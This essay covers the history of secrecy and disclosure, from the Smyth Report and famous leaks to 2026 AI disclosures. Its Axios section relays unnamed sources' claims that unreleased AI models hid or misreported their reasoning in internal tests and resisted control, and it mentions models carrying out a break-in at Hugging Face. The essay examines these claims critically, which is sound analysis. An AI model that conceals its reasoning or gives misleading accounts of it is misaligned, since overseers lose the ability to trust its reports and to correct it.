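Smyth believed that events had proved Groves right about leaks, though he gave no count of leaks before and after. The limits Groves had set on disclosure later changed. Truman at first forbade further releases, but scientists wanted more freedom to publish and contractors wanted the Army to declassify their wartime reports. In early November 1945 Groves asked Tolman to draft a policy, according to *Smyth and Tolman Committee Reports*, published by OSTI, the Energy Department's scientific information office. Tolman's committee of scientists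 sorted the project's subjects into three groups: those to release at once, those whose release would serve the country's long-term interests, and those to keep secret. By the end of 1946 reviewers had cleared about 500 documents, which many outside scientists dismissed as insignificant.

### Did the report help the Soviet Union?

Opponents of publication argued that the report would give away too much and help the Soviet Union. The British were especially reluctant. The Americans needed British assent under the Quebec Agreement of 1943, and the British gave it only under pressure.

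In *Red Cloud at Dawn* (2009), the historian Michael Gordin considered the critics more right than wrong. Groves had guarded the most advanced technical details, but a general outline could still save a lot of time for a country starting its own programme. Soviet officials learned how large an effort they would need and which methods were worth trying. They used the report as a checklist of problems and as a textbook for thousands of engineers new to the subject. A Russian edition was available by late 1946, and the designers of the first Soviet bomb read it (Rindzevičiūtė, Falcone and colleagues, *Roundtable Review 15-11*, 2023).

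Smyth's main defence was that the "great disclosure" happened at Hiroshima. Physicists everywhere already knew the basic principles, and the bombing showed them that a weapon was possible. Any large industrial country could then build one in time. He doubted that either published information or spying had mattered much by comparison. He also pointed out that the United States had never released official information about the hydrogen bomb, yet the Soviet Union built one very quickly. This argument is weaker than it looks, because by then the Soviet Union had a working nuclear industry and several years of experience with bombs.

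Soviet espionage provides better evidence for Smyth's side. The first Soviet test, in 1949, used the American implosion design, which the report did not mention. Klaus Fuchs and another Los Alamos physicist, Ted Hall, had supplied it. Von Hippel concludes in *Smyth's Report Drew Secrecy Lines and Was Not Misinformation* that other countries found the report useful for teaching but had to work out the details for themselves. Even with stolen details, Soviet engineers had to run experiments to measure the properties of their own solder, washers and glues, which differed from American ones.

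The report probably saved Soviet managers some time in planning and training, while the secrets that the reviewers had cut reached Moscow by another route. Nobody can say how many months each source saved, because the Soviet programme had both. American scientists overestimated how long secrecy could last. In a record of October 1945 published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, an official reported their unanimous view that the secret of building the bomb would keep for only five to fifteen years, but it lasted four.

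### Radiation and the charge of a cover-up

Smyth wrote far more about physics than about chemistry, metallurgy or engineering, and for years chemists and metallurgists sent him angry letters about it. Physics was less dominant in the workforce than in his account. At Los Alamos in August 1944, the physics divisions had about 20% of the staff, chemistry 22%, and engineering and ordnance 28%.

In a 2017 article for *The Atlantic*, the historian Jimena Canales proposed that officials deliberately presented the bomb as a triumph of physics so that the public would not associate it with the poison gas of the First World War. She noted that Smyth and Conant had both worked on chemical weapons in that war, that project members had discussed radioactive poisons, and that some Chicago scientists had argued against using the bomb partly because people might compare it to prohibited weapons.

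Wellerstein rejects this explanation. Many of the drafts, letters and rules for the report survive, and he has found nothing in them that connects its emphasis on physics with poison gas. He prefers two explanations from Rebecca Press Schwartz's 2008 dissertation on the report: physics was easier to declassify, and Smyth, a physicist, thought it the most interesting part. Canales replied that she was now even more convinced of her thesis, but offered no further evidence.

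The dates also weaken her argument. Officials finished the text by 31 July, when they did not expect radiation sickness to be a serious problem because they assumed that the blast and fire would kill anyone close enough to receive a dangerous dose. On 8 August the *New York Times* printed a claim by a scientist who had been connected with the project that Hiroshima would stay radioactive for seventy years. Groves quickly silenced him. The copies that journalists received three days later included extra sentences explaining that a bomb exploding high in the air leaves most of its radioactivity off the ground. The seventy-year claim was wrong, so the addition may have been a fair correction, but it shows how quickly officials had become sensitive about radioactivity.

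The charge of a cover-up fits Groves's response to the casualties much better than it fits the Smyth Report. Later in August, when Japanese reports described people dying of radiation sickness, Groves issued a strong denial. He and his colleagues worked to suppress or discredit the reports because they feared that Americans would sympathise with the victims and turn against the bomb. He also pushed Oppenheimer into defending the bomb as not especially radioactive. The reports genuinely surprised Groves and his colleagues, but they had no grounds for denying them without investigating.

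The Army controlled technical information about the bomb, but not what reporters could see in Japan. In early September Homer Bigart of the *New York Herald Tribune* visited Hiroshima and reported that about 100 people a day were still dying. He attributed most of the deaths to burns and infection, but hinted at the illness that doctors later recognised as radiation sickness. In August 1946 the *New Yorker* devoted all the editorial space in one issue to John Hersey's account of six survivors.

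### The fight over control of atomic energy

Americans learned of the bomb only after it had been used, but they could still debate who should control it in future. In early October 1945, Andrew May and Edwin Johnson introduced a bill in Congress that the War Department had prepared. Its drafters had reportedly relied on earlier work by Bush and Conant. *Classification Under the Atomic Energy Act* attributes much of the opposition to project scientists at Chicago and Oak Ridge, who objected that the May–Johnson bill gave the military too much power over atomic energy and imposed excessive secrecy. Congress did not pass the bill.

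Smyth found it hard to see how this debate could have happened with less information. He had an obvious interest in thinking so, and the leading opponents knew much more than his book contained. But the book gave them facts they could discuss in public without risking prosecution, and it helped other citizens follow the argument.

Senator Brien McMahon introduced a rival bill on 20 December. He wanted to leave basic scientific information free and restrict only the related technical information, but Congress had trouble defining the boundary between the two. Early in 1946 news broke of Soviet atomic spying in Canada and the United States, and members who already doubted that the Espionage Act was strong enough became more worried. Congress kept McMahon's civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took control from the Army, but abandoned his plan to leave basic scientific information free.

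The Atomic Energy Act became law on 1 August 1946, after open debate in Congress and a year after the United States published the Smyth Report. It was the strictest information law the country had ever adopted. It created a category called Restricted Data, which covered "all data concerning the manufacture or utilization of atomic weapons", the production of fissionable material and the use of that material to generate power. Unlike ordinary classified information, this data was secret by law from the start, without an official having to classify it, and stayed secret unless the Atomic Energy Commission released it.

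### South Africa's announcement of 1993

The American government announced the atomic bomb while it was still producing the weapon, whereas South Africa disclosed its nuclear weapons only after giving them up. On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk told parliament that the country had built six of a planned seven nuclear devices as a limited deterrent. South Africa had dismantled them before it joined the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty in July 1991. De Klerk said he had also ordered the destruction of the design information, so the method would stay secret.

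Unlike Truman, who did not have to persuade anyone that the United States had an atomic bomb, de Klerk had to persuade foreign governments that South Africa no longer had any. A speech could not prove this, so he offered international inspectors access to the former weapons sites and to the records of how much nuclear material the country had produced, so that they could check whether any was missing. South African voters could now judge the programme's cost and purpose, but only after their government had decided to build the weapons and then to destroy them.

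## Leaks from governments and companies

Truman and de Klerk decided when to tell the public about their countries' bombs. In a leak, someone with legitimate access to a secret passes it on without permission, so the people in charge no longer make that decision.

Suppose an engineer working on the code-breaking machine in the salt mine copies a page of its plans. If she gives the page to a newspaper on her own initiative, it is a leak. If the minister told her to, it is a plant, though the newspaper's readers couldn't tell the difference. If she gives it to the rival state's embassy, it is usually called espionage, and the public learns nothing because the embassy will keep the information to itself. A burglar who takes the page from her desk is a thief, not a leaker, because he never had legitimate access. If she leaves the page on a train, it is an accidental exposure, because she did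 not choose to pass it to anyone.

Whistleblowing means reporting conduct that the speaker believes to be illegal or dangerous, and it can overlap with leaking. An engineer who tells an authorised inspector that a secret machine is reading citizens' letters is a whistleblower but not a leaker. If she tells a newspaper, she is both, usually with less legal protection. American officials can lawfully classify a document that describes a crime if they have a reason other than hiding the crime. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *What We Owe Whistleblowers* notes that officials often classify documents about unlawful conduct.

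*The Leaky Leviathan* (Pozen, 2013) uses a narrower working definition of a leak, which requires the speaker to be a government insider who expects anonymity and the recipient to be a member of the media. Edward Snowden fits the anonymity condition poorly, because he publicly identified himself three days after the first newspaper stories about PRISM, though Pozen counted him as a clear leaker. Pozen also warned that some apparent leaks have no leaker, because a reporter may assemble a secret from many harmless pieces of information, as John Raper largely did with Los Alamos.

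### Why governments punish so few leakers

American presidents regularly denounce leaks, but their administrations hardly ever prosecute anyone for them. Pozen counted roughly a dozen criminal cases over leaks to the media in the Espionage Act's first 96 years. Even among leaks that officials had reported to the Justice Department or documented publicly, fewer than 0.3% had led to charges. Between 2005 and 2009, agencies reported an average of 37 leaks a year to the department, which investigated about 15% of them.

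Pozen argued that the US government rarely prosecutes leakers partly because senior officials benefit from leaks and so tolerate them. He thought the usual explanation, that leakers are hard to catch and that a trial could reveal more secrets, was incomplete. The Justice Department could subpoena journalists for their sources, but its own rules made this a last resort.

Pozen's main example is the CIA's classified drone programme in Yemen. Unnamed American officials told reporters what the programme was for and that Yemen's government had consented to the strikes. If the White House approved these disclosures, it could defend the programme to voters without embarrassing Yemen's leaders or having to answer further questions. This works only if readers cannot be sure that the White House was behind the story. If prosecutors charged a dozen leakers a year, people would start to assume that any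 unpunished disclosure had been authorised. Pozen concluded that the government has to tolerate some unauthorised leaks to keep the authorised ones deniable.

He also argued that most disclosures are neither fully authorised nor fully unauthorised, and called these "pleaks". An assistant secretary may, for example, have permission to discuss a subject with a reporter but not to reveal a particular fact. Whether this counts as a leak depends on how close the official is to the president, and whether the president would welcome the disclosure and would have let this official make it in this way. Investigating such cases might lead to the White House. In the 2000s a special prosecutor investigating the exposure of a CIA officer secured the conviction of the vice-president's chief of staff for perjury and obstruction.

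The political scientist Rahul Sagar doubted that this explains why the government tolerates truly unauthorised leaks. *Creaky Leviathan* (Sagar, 2013) pointed out that experienced observers can often identify a planted leak by asking who benefits from it. Several had already concluded that the White House was behind the drone stories, so letting real leakers go free would have done little to disguise the planted ones. Sagar put more weight on the practical limits of enforcement. If prosecutors routinely subpoenaed American reporters, leakers would go to foreign publishers, and lie detectors are too unreliable to identify the culprits. The press and civil liberties groups also make enforcement politically difficult. When the Justice Department seized Associated Press phone records after a story about an al-Qaeda plot, a newspaper association condemned the department but did not criticise the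 story.

Sagar's objection is strongest for leaks such as Snowden's, which no senior official could have wanted. Pozen's theory fits the everyday disclosures of senior officials much better, and these are by his account the majority of leaks. The later rise in prosecutions does not show which of them is right. Eight of the cases Pozen counted came under President Obama, and the American Constitution Society (2017) reported that the Trump administration had also signalled an aggressive approach. Digital records may have made leakers easier to identify, which would support Sagar. But Pozen also observed that a handful of prosecutions was enough for critics to accuse Obama's White House of hypocrisy about its own anonymous briefings, as his theory would predict.

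### The Glomar Explorer, 1975

In 1968 a Soviet submarine carrying three nuclear missiles sank in the Pacific, about 1,560 miles north-west of Hawaii. The CIA built a ship, the *Hughes Glomar Explorer*, to lift it from a depth of more than three miles. The billionaire Howard Hughes provided the cover story that he owned the ship and would use it to mine the seabed. In the summer of 1974 the crew raised part of the submarine, but the rest broke off and sank. Outside estimates of the cost were as high as $500 million, according to *Project Azorian* (Aid, Burr and Blanton, 2010).

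Several people revealed the secret, but not all of them were leakers. Time's *Show and Tell?* reports that Seymour Hersh of the *New York Times* had heard the project's supposed code name by 1973. It also reports that a crewman, who fits the definition of a leaker exactly, told Lloyd Shearer of *Parade* magazine about the mission in September 1974.

The other source was a burglary in June 1974, when thieves broke into the offices of Hughes's Summa Corporation and took a document connecting him with the CIA and the ship. According to the CIA's *The Exposing of Project AZORIAN*, the agency asked the FBI to help recover the document, and the FBI brought in the Los Angeles police. The search attracted attention, and a tipster gave the *Los Angeles Times* a garbled version of the story.

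William Colby, the director of the CIA, spent months asking journalists to keep quiet, and he confirmed the basic facts to Shearer to persuade him not to publish. On 8 February 1975 (the CIA gives the date as the 7th), the *Los Angeles Times* printed its story on the front page, then moved it to page 18 at Colby's request. Time's *The Great Submarine Snatch* reports that the story wrongly placed the wreck in the Atlantic. Hersh and others agreed to wait, but the columnist Jack Anderson refused and broadcast the story nationally on 18 March. Hersh published his account the next day.

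That morning President Ford met his advisers. James Schlesinger, the Secretary of Defense, wanted to admit the bare facts because nobody would believe a denial. Colby disagreed. In 1960 President Eisenhower had admitted that an American U-2 spy plane was flying over the Soviet Union when it was shot down, and Colby believed this had made the crisis worse. He argued that official confirmation would put pressure on Moscow to respond. Ford took Colby's advice, and the administration neither confirmed nor denied the stories.

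The journalist Harriet Ann Phillippi then requested records of the CIA's efforts to discourage reporting on the project. The agency replied that it could "neither confirm nor deny" that such records existed. This was the first such reply to a Freedom of Information request, and officials still call these replies Glomar responses. The Office of Government Information Services (2024) explains that confirming the records existed would have counted as official acknowledgement, which the press stories did not.

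When Phillippi challenged this reply, the appeals court sent the case back because the trial judge had examined secret affidavits before requiring the CIA to justify itself in public as fully as it could, according to a later opinion in *Phillippi v. CIA*. Many accounts, including that of Aid and colleagues, say instead that the courts upheld the reply. After the ruling, the new Carter administration dropped the reply, and in May 1977 it acknowledged the CIA's role. The wording survived, and other agencies use it.

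Publicity ended the project. The CIA had been planning a second voyage to recover the lost section, but by late June the Soviet Union had posted a ship at the site, and the White House cancelled the mission. Nobody knows for certain when Soviet officials first found out. The CIA insisted that they had missed the February story, whereas the U.S. Naval Institute suggests they may have known before the journalists did. The CIA released a heavily cut internal history of the operation in 2010. By then the CIA's involvement had long been one of its "most open secrets", according to *The Glomar Explorer in Film and Print*, Robarge's review in the agency's own journal.

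### Mordechai Vanunu, 1986

Mordechai Vanunu worked as a technician at Israel's nuclear centre near Dimona for about nine years and secretly took dozens of photographs inside it before he left in 1985. He was entitled to know much of what he later described, but not to bring in a camera, so his account of the plant fits the definition of a leak better than his photographs do.

Vanunu gave both to the *Sunday Times* in London. The newspaper had nuclear scientists question him and check his evidence, and published the story on 5 October 1986. Foreign governments and many journalists already believed that Israel had the bomb, so its existence was a shallow secret. Vanunu provided evidence of the arsenal's scale and of how the plant operated. The newspaper's experts used his plutonium production figures to estimate that Israel had enough material for 100 to 200 weapons, many more than outsiders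 had generally assumed.

Before the story appeared, an Israeli agent befriended Vanunu in London and persuaded him to fly to Rome, where other agents seized him and took him to Israel by sea. A court tried him behind closed doors, convicted him of treason and espionage in 1988 and sentenced him to 18 years in prison, of which he spent more than 11 in solitary confinement. He had given his information to a newspaper, not a foreign government, but Israeli law did not distinguish between leaking and espionage.

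Israel's official policy is still to neither confirm nor deny that it has nuclear weapons. Outside experts revised their estimates of the arsenal, but Israeli citizens still had no official facts to debate.

### Edward Snowden and PRISM, 2013

Edward Snowden worked for a contractor at the National Security Agency (NSA), which intercepts foreign communications for the United States. In 2013 he gave a very large number of its files to journalists, including reporters for the *Guardian* and the *Washington Post*. Sagar notes that Snowden defended his choice of the *Guardian*, a British newspaper, partly by citing the risk that American authorities would subpoena journalists in the United States.

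On 6 June both newspapers described PRISM, a programme through which the NSA obtained emails, chats and other data from nine American internet companies, including Google, Microsoft and Apple. Most citizens did not know the programme existed, though they might have guessed that the agency read some foreign emails. The newspapers had internal slides to support the story, so officials could not easily dismiss it as a rumour.

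The slides were genuine, but they misled many readers about the method. Their author had written them for colleagues who already knew how the system worked. The slides described collection "directly from the servers" of the companies, and reporters at first took this to mean that the agency could search those servers at will. The companies denied it. Officials then explained that the government sent the companies legal demands for data on particular foreign targets, and that the companies had to comply.

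James Clapper, the Director of National Intelligence, acknowledged PRISM almost at once and condemned the disclosure. Two days after the stories appeared, he declassified some details of the programme, chiefly to correct the reporting. Prosecutors charged Snowden under the Espionage Act later that month, while he was in Hong Kong, and he then went to Russia. In 2015 Congress ended the NSA's bulk collection of Americans' telephone records, which Snowden's files had also exposed, but left PRISM in place.

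Pozen distinguished "specific" leaks of a few facts from "general" leaks of huge numbers of documents. He classed Snowden's leak as general, along with Daniel Ellsberg's leak of a 7,000-page study of the Vietnam War and Chelsea Manning's leak of 250,000 diplomatic cables. He knew of no senior policymaker who had been accused of a general leak. Senior officials have less need to hand over documents, because reporters are more inclined to believe what they say. This difference helps to explain why the government pursued Snowden so hard, since punishing a contractor who had taken thousands of files put few of its own senior officials at risk.

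### Google's Project Maven and Dragonfly, 2018

Employees leaked two Google projects in the same year, and both leaks had their greatest effect on other employees. One was Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to identify objects in drone footage. The Pentagon had announced the programme in 2017 but had not disclosed that Google was working on it.

Some Google employees learned of the company's contract with the Pentagon for Project Maven and argued about it on internal message boards. People inside the company told the technology site Gizmodo, which published the story in March 2018. Google confirmed that it was supplying software and said the system only flagged images for people to review. More than 3,000 employees signed a letter asking the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to cancel the contract, and about a dozen resigned. In June Google said it would not renew the contract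 and published principles in which it pledged not to build AI for weapons. The Pentagon continued Maven with other companies, and Google dropped the pledge in 2025.

Dragonfly was a secret Google project to build a search engine for China that would have blocked results on subjects such as human rights and peaceful protest. Only a few hundred of Google's roughly 88,000 employees knew about it when a source gave internal documents to the news site The Intercept, which reported on them on 1 August 2018. Google at first refused to comment on what it called speculation about future plans. About 1,400 employees signed a letter asking for more openness, and several resigned.

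Pichai discussed the project publicly in October, and in December he told a congressional committee that Google had no plans to launch it. In July 2019 another executive told the Senate that Google had ended it. The leak probably contributed a good deal to that decision, but politicians and human rights groups were also criticising Google, and the company never said the leak was the reason.

Google's managers had far less power to deter leaks than the Israeli or American governments. They could fire a leaker but not imprison one, and they needed engineers who could easily find other jobs. Employees who learned about the project also had real power over it, unlike the welders and machinists at Oak Ridge.

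### The Axios report of November 2026

On 24 November 2026 the American news site Axios published *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a story about AI systems that OpenAI and Anthropic had trained but not released. Mills relied on more than two dozen unnamed sources, both employees and people outside the companies, whom she described as familiar with the companies' internal debates. The story makes several kinds of claim, some much better supported than others.

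| Claim | Support given |
|---|---|
| Unreleased models carried out the break-in at Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models | A public incident, which OpenAI had acknowledged |
| Unreleased models have produced new mathematics | Results already made public, including what Mills describes as a proof of the Riemann hypothesis |
| Leading figures at both firms worry about the pace of development | Their own public posts |
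| Unreleased models are far more powerful than released ones | Unnamed sources |
| Models in internal tests have hidden their reasoning or given misleading accounts of it | Unnamed sources |
| Insiders are debating whether to stop releasing new models, or stop training them | Unnamed sources |
| Executives may put profit before safety | Employees' opinions |

The existence of unreleased models was therefore already public. The sources added descriptions of how the models behaved in tests and how alarmed some employees were. Their strongest claim was that the models are difficult or impossible to control, but they provided no test records that an outsider could examine. The one researcher Mills quotes at length was talking about what would happen if companies made models smarter than people, and she also reports that no internal model is smarter than people yet.

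In their quoted replies, neither company addressed the test results. An OpenAI spokesperson said that the company had adopted new safety requirements that could slow its releases. Anthropic's spokesperson said that keeping a model internal "doesn't make it safe", that the company might slow down even to its own disadvantage, and that it had delayed the early training of one recent model to improve security. Anthropic did not dispute that it had such models, and it came close to agreeing with the employees about the risk.

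The story rests on leaks in the strict sense only if the companies had not allowed the sources to talk, and Mills does not say whether they had. Some of the sources probably were leakers, because it is hard to see why an executive would authorise staff to call the leadership "out of touch". Others may have been closer to Pozen's half-authorised officials, since an executive might like readers to think that the firm's models are too powerful to sell.

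Most early reactions demanded better evidence or action. Representative Greg Casar said the public deserved to hear directly from the employees, according to International Business Times UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn*, and Senator Brian Schatz called it indefensible to wait until the next year to act. Tom's Hardware's *Frontier AI employees alarmed* presented the story as a set of claims. It also quoted Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, who said the laboratories would have to shut down if their models proved unsafe but called such fears a distraction.

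### Was the exposure of Claude Mythos a leak?

On 26 March 2026, *Fortune* reported that Anthropic had left an unpublished announcement of an unreleased model, Claude Mythos, where anyone could find it. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing ‘step change’ in capabilities*, credits the discovery to Roy Paz of LayerX Security and Alexandre Pauwels of the University of Cambridge, who found the material separately. Pauwels counted nearly 3,000 unpublished files.

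The leak happened because the software Anthropic used to publish its website made every uploaded file public unless a user marked it private, as Nolan's *Anthropic left details of an unreleased model, invite-only CEO retreat* (2026) explains. Anyone who knew how to query the system could retrieve drafts without logging in. Anthropic closed access after *Fortune* contacted it and blamed "human error".

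In the draft, Anthropic called Mythos by far the most powerful model it had ever developed. It wrote that the model was far ahead of any other in its ability to attack computer systems, and that the company would first offer access to organisations that could use the model to improve their defences. When *Fortune* asked, Anthropic confirmed that it was testing a new model with a small group of customers and called it "a step change". The public learned that the model existed and roughly what it could do, but not how Anthropic had built it.

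This was an accidental exposure and does not meet the definition of a leak, although the headlines called it one. Somebody at Anthropic had legitimate access to the draft, and nobody had authorised its release, but there is no evidence that anyone chose to pass it to outsiders. The researchers who found it had no duty to keep it secret. Official confirmation followed the same day.

Anthropic probably did not plant the leak, although the draft was flattering and the company intended to publish something like it. The other leaked files included details of a private retreat for chief executives and an image whose title referred to an employee's parental leave. The Decoder's *Anthropic leak reveals new model "Claude Mythos"* (2026) describes two versions of the draft that differed only in the model's name, which suggests that the company had not yet decided what to call it. A few days later,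 Anthropic accidentally released the source code of its programming tool Claude Code (Nolan, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code*, 2026). Anthropic was about to sell a model on its value for computer security, so it had little to gain from two such mistakes in a week.

### When people disbelieve a true leak

People often disbelieved true accounts of secret programmes, as Representative Engel did when he heard about the atomic bomb. A week before the *Sunday Times* printed Vanunu's story, the *Sunday Mirror* published his photograph and suggested he was a hoaxer. Leaks also tend to contain mistakes, such as the Atlantic submarine, which give readers a reason to reject the true parts.

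Anonymous leaks are harder to judge where exaggeration is common. Suppose that in one year people make 100 anonymous claims that some laboratory has built an astonishing AI model, and that five are true. A reader who cannot tell them apart should give each claim a 5% chance of being true. If three of the five truthful sources supply convincing documents, and three of the other 95 sources forge them, a claim with documents has a 50% chance of being true, while one without them has a chance of about 2%.

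If another 200 false claims appear and the same share come with forged documents, the chance that a documented claim is true falls to about one in four, even though the truthful sources have done nothing differently. A company with something to hide could therefore spread exaggerated stories about itself so that the true one looked like another exaggeration. None of the cases above shows a company doing this, and ordinary marketing may have much the same effect unintentionally. Better tools for forging documents would lower the chance further.

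A large number of sources is weaker evidence than it seems if they all heard the same story from the same colleagues. Two dozen employees would be strong evidence if they had seen different tests, but would add little to one person's account if they had all attended the same alarming meeting. Mills reports the total but not how many of her sources had seen the models' behaviour first-hand. The Mythos story was more credible because two researchers had found the files independently and the company then confirmed the model. Comparable evidence for the claims about uncontrollable models would be test logs that outside experts could check, or named employees willing to answer questions about what they had seen.

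## Choosing whether to show a secret capability

A government's secret weapon cannot deter a rival that has never heard of it, but revealing the weapon lets the rival's engineers start working on a defence. If a government announced that it could break a rival's codes, for example, the rival would probably change them within days. A company with an unreleased AI model has a similar problem, because competitors can learn what to aim for from any result good enough to impress investors.

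### Conceal or reveal

The political scientists Brendan Green and Austin Long examined this dilemma in *Conceal or Reveal?* (*International Security*, winter 2019/20). They studied clandestine military capabilities, meaning those that lose much of their value if the other side learns of them in time to respond. A state can save such a capability for a war by hiding it, but it may gain something in peacetime by revealing it, since a rival that expects to do badly in a war has reason to be more cautious.

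Green and Long argued that the choice depends mainly on how easily the rival could counter the capability once it knew about it, and on how unique the capability is. Uniqueness matters because a state with several ways of doing the same job can still do it after losing one. They expected states to hide capabilities that are unique and easy to counter, and to be more willing to reveal those that are neither.

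They tested this on the US-Soviet nuclear competition late in the Cold War. The US Navy had become good at finding and following Soviet missile submarines using seabed microphones, aircraft or its own submarines, and the Soviet navy would need years to build quieter boats. American officials let Moscow see much of this ability, and in 1986 the Navy published a strategy that openly threatened those submarines. Officials were far more secretive about Canopy Wing, a programme for disrupting the communications Soviet leaders would use to order a nuclear strike. Soviet engineers could have repaired a particular weakness fairly quickly if they had known of it, and the Americans had no obvious substitute for the programme.

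Both decisions fit the theory, but they come from a single rivalry whose records are still partly closed. Nobody can count the capabilities that governments have never revealed.

### The choice as an inequality

A simple inequality captures most of the argument. A state should reveal a capability if

p × B > q × L

Here p is the probability that the rival believes the claim and changes its behaviour, and B is what that change is worth. q is how much the disclosure raises the probability that the rival finds a working defence, and L is what the state then loses. A capability that is easy to counter has a higher q, and a unique one has a higher L.

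Suppose a navy can track a rival's submarines and is deciding whether to reveal this, using invented numbers. Revealing it has a 60% chance of making the rival more cautious, which would be worth 50 points, so the expected gain is 30. It also raises by 40 percentage points the chance that the rival learns to evade the tracking. If the navy has a second method that is half as good, it would lose 50 points from evasion. The expected loss is then 20, so it should reveal the capability. If it has no second method, it would lose 100 points and the expected loss is 40, so it should keep the capability secret.

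In practice p and q tend to rise together, because the details that convince a rival also help its engineers. A demonstration, such as the bombing of Hiroshima, avoids much of this problem. If the rival already knows what would be disclosed, q is close to zero and disclosure does very little harm.

### Stealth aircraft, 1980 and 1988

Stealth aircraft have shapes and materials that reflect very little energy back to a radar. On 22 August 1980 Harold Brown, the US Secretary of Defense, announced that American engineers had developed this technology and that existing air defences could not successfully intercept aircraft built with it. He withheld the designs and anything else he thought would help someone counter the aircraft. Brown explained that more people had learned of the work as it grew and as Congress debated a new bomber. Several news organisations had just reported it, and he did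 not think a denial would be credible.

President Carter was running for re-election that November. He had cancelled the B-1 bomber in 1977, and his opponent, Ronald Reagan, was accusing him of neglecting defence. A secret aircraft better than the B-1 gave Carter a strong reply, and Reagan charged the administration with giving away a military secret to win votes. The most awkward evidence for the charge came from Benjamin Schemmer, the editor of *Armed Forces Journal*, who had held back a story about stealth since 1978 at the Pentagon's request. He told a House subcommittee that William Perry, the Pentagon's head of research, had planted the story by giving him material to publish just before Brown's announcement.

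Brown's explanation and Reagan's charge could both be true. There had been leaks, but officials could have declined to comment, as Ford administration officials did about the *Glomar Explorer*. The inequality also assumes that whoever makes the decision bears the loss. A president facing an election may count votes as part of B, while the pilots who face the improved air defences serve under a later president.

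Revealing stealth seems to have done little military harm. Soviet engineers had more than ten years' notice before the Gulf War of 1991, when F-117 stealth aircraft bombed heavily defended Baghdad and all returned. Iraq did not have the Soviet Union's best defences, so this was not a full test. But knowing that stealth existed was not enough to defeat it cheaply, and the Soviet Union had a vast network of conventional radars to replace. However, Serbian forces shot down an F-117 in 1999 with an old Soviet missile.

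The F-117 itself stayed officially secret for much longer. It first flew in 1981, and its pilots trained at night from a remote base in Nevada. The Pentagon acknowledged it on 10 November 1988, two days after a presidential election, and released one blurred photograph. By then a company had been selling a popular plastic model of a supposed American stealth fighter for two years. The model had smooth curves, whereas the real aircraft was made of flat panels, but the public already knew roughly what the Pentagon was hiding. People learned mainly the aircraft's name, numbers and shape. The Air Force could now fly it in daylight and train with other units, which had become worth more than the remaining secrecy.

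### Why AI companies show mathematics

A company that reveals an unreleased AI model hopes to gain customers, investors, recruits or influence over regulation, but it risks helping its competitors. Mathematical proofs are unusually well suited to showing what such a model can do, because specialists can check them without access to the model, and they contain almost no information about how the company built it.

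Companies especially need evidence of this kind. In 2025 OpenAI staff said that the company's GPT-5 model had found solutions to ten unsolved problems posed by the mathematician Paul Erdős. Thomas Bloom, who runs the website that lists the problems, explained that he had marked them "open" only because he personally knew of no solution. The Decoder's *Leading OpenAI researcher announced a GPT-5 math breakthrough that never happened* reports that the model had found existing papers that Bloom had missed.

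Mathematicians can rely even less on trust by writing a proof in Lean, a programming language that lets a computer check every step. The computer confirms that the proof establishes the statement in the code, but people still have to confirm that this is the statement they care about.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

In September 2026 OpenAI said that an internal model had solved more than 100 long-standing problems, without naming them. Mathematicians complained that they had nothing to examine. On 6 October the company published 722 manuscripts, grouped into 372 families of related results. According to International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*, they included a claimed proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, an important open question in theoretical computer science.

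Outsiders could read every argument and run the Lean code where it existed. In late November, Infobae's *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos* (2026) reported that about 42% of the main results had a Lean version. Experts have to check the others line by line. Andrew Sutherland of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology expected most of the results to be correct or repairable, but thought some proofs would contain errors, possibly serious ones.

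OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts within a day. Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems* explains that a sign error invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more. OpenAI said it found the problems in an internal audit, whereas Infobae credits outside experts with finding the error. If the company is right, it published before finishing its own checks.

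Access to a manuscript is also of limited use if nobody has time to read it. Kevin Buzzard, a number theorist at Imperial College London, looked at 30 manuscripts in his field and found only seven relevant and one formally verified, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Roland Bauerschmidt of New York University called some of the texts AI rubbish and said he would probably have deleted them if a stranger had emailed them.

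Outsiders could check much less about the model. OpenAI released some summaries of the model's reasoning and estimated that an average result took as much computing as three hours of work by ChatGPT Pro, one of its public products. It did not publish the prompts or the model's name, so outsiders could not repeat the work or judge how much human guidance went into it. The company had posed roughly 4,000 problems but published only the results it considered significant, so 372 out of 4,000, or about 9%, is not a success rate. Sutherland wanted it to list the failures too. Some of the questions were so specialised that several mathematicians suspected the model had thought of them itself.

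On 26 October OpenAI announced three further results but released the model's work for only two. The third concerned Yang–Mills theory, which underlies much of particle physics, and the company gave the 1,147-page proof to a committee of five physicists. The committee wanted to be convinced that the proof was correct before releasing it, according to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up*. Until the committee releases it, outsiders have only OpenAI's announcement.

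### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, posed in 1859, concerns the zeros of a function that describes how prime numbers are distributed. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced that he had proved it with Claude, the company's AI model. He published a four-page note and about 17 million lines of Lean code. Mills reported in Axios that he had used an unreleased "research" version of Claude.

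Volunteers checked the proof in about a day. The Lean and Mathlib communities' *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) sets out what they did:

- They took the statement of the hypothesis from Mathlib, a shared library of mathematics in Lean, where experts had already vetted it.
- Dozens of people compiled Alpöge's code and obtained the same proof file.
- Two independent tools confirmed that the code proved exactly Mathlib's statement.
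- Several proof checkers, written in different programming languages, accepted the file. Two of these checkers come with their own formal proofs that they cannot accept a false proof, assuming standard set theory.

The communities declared "full confidence" in the result. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* points out that Alpöge could be wrong only if all the checking programs had unnoticed bugs. This is much stronger evidence than OpenAI offered for most of its manuscripts. It also avoids a difficulty with OpenAI's September solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about fluid flow. A team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that OpenAI's Lean code did not match the proof in its paper, although Hansen thought the code probably contained a valid solution.

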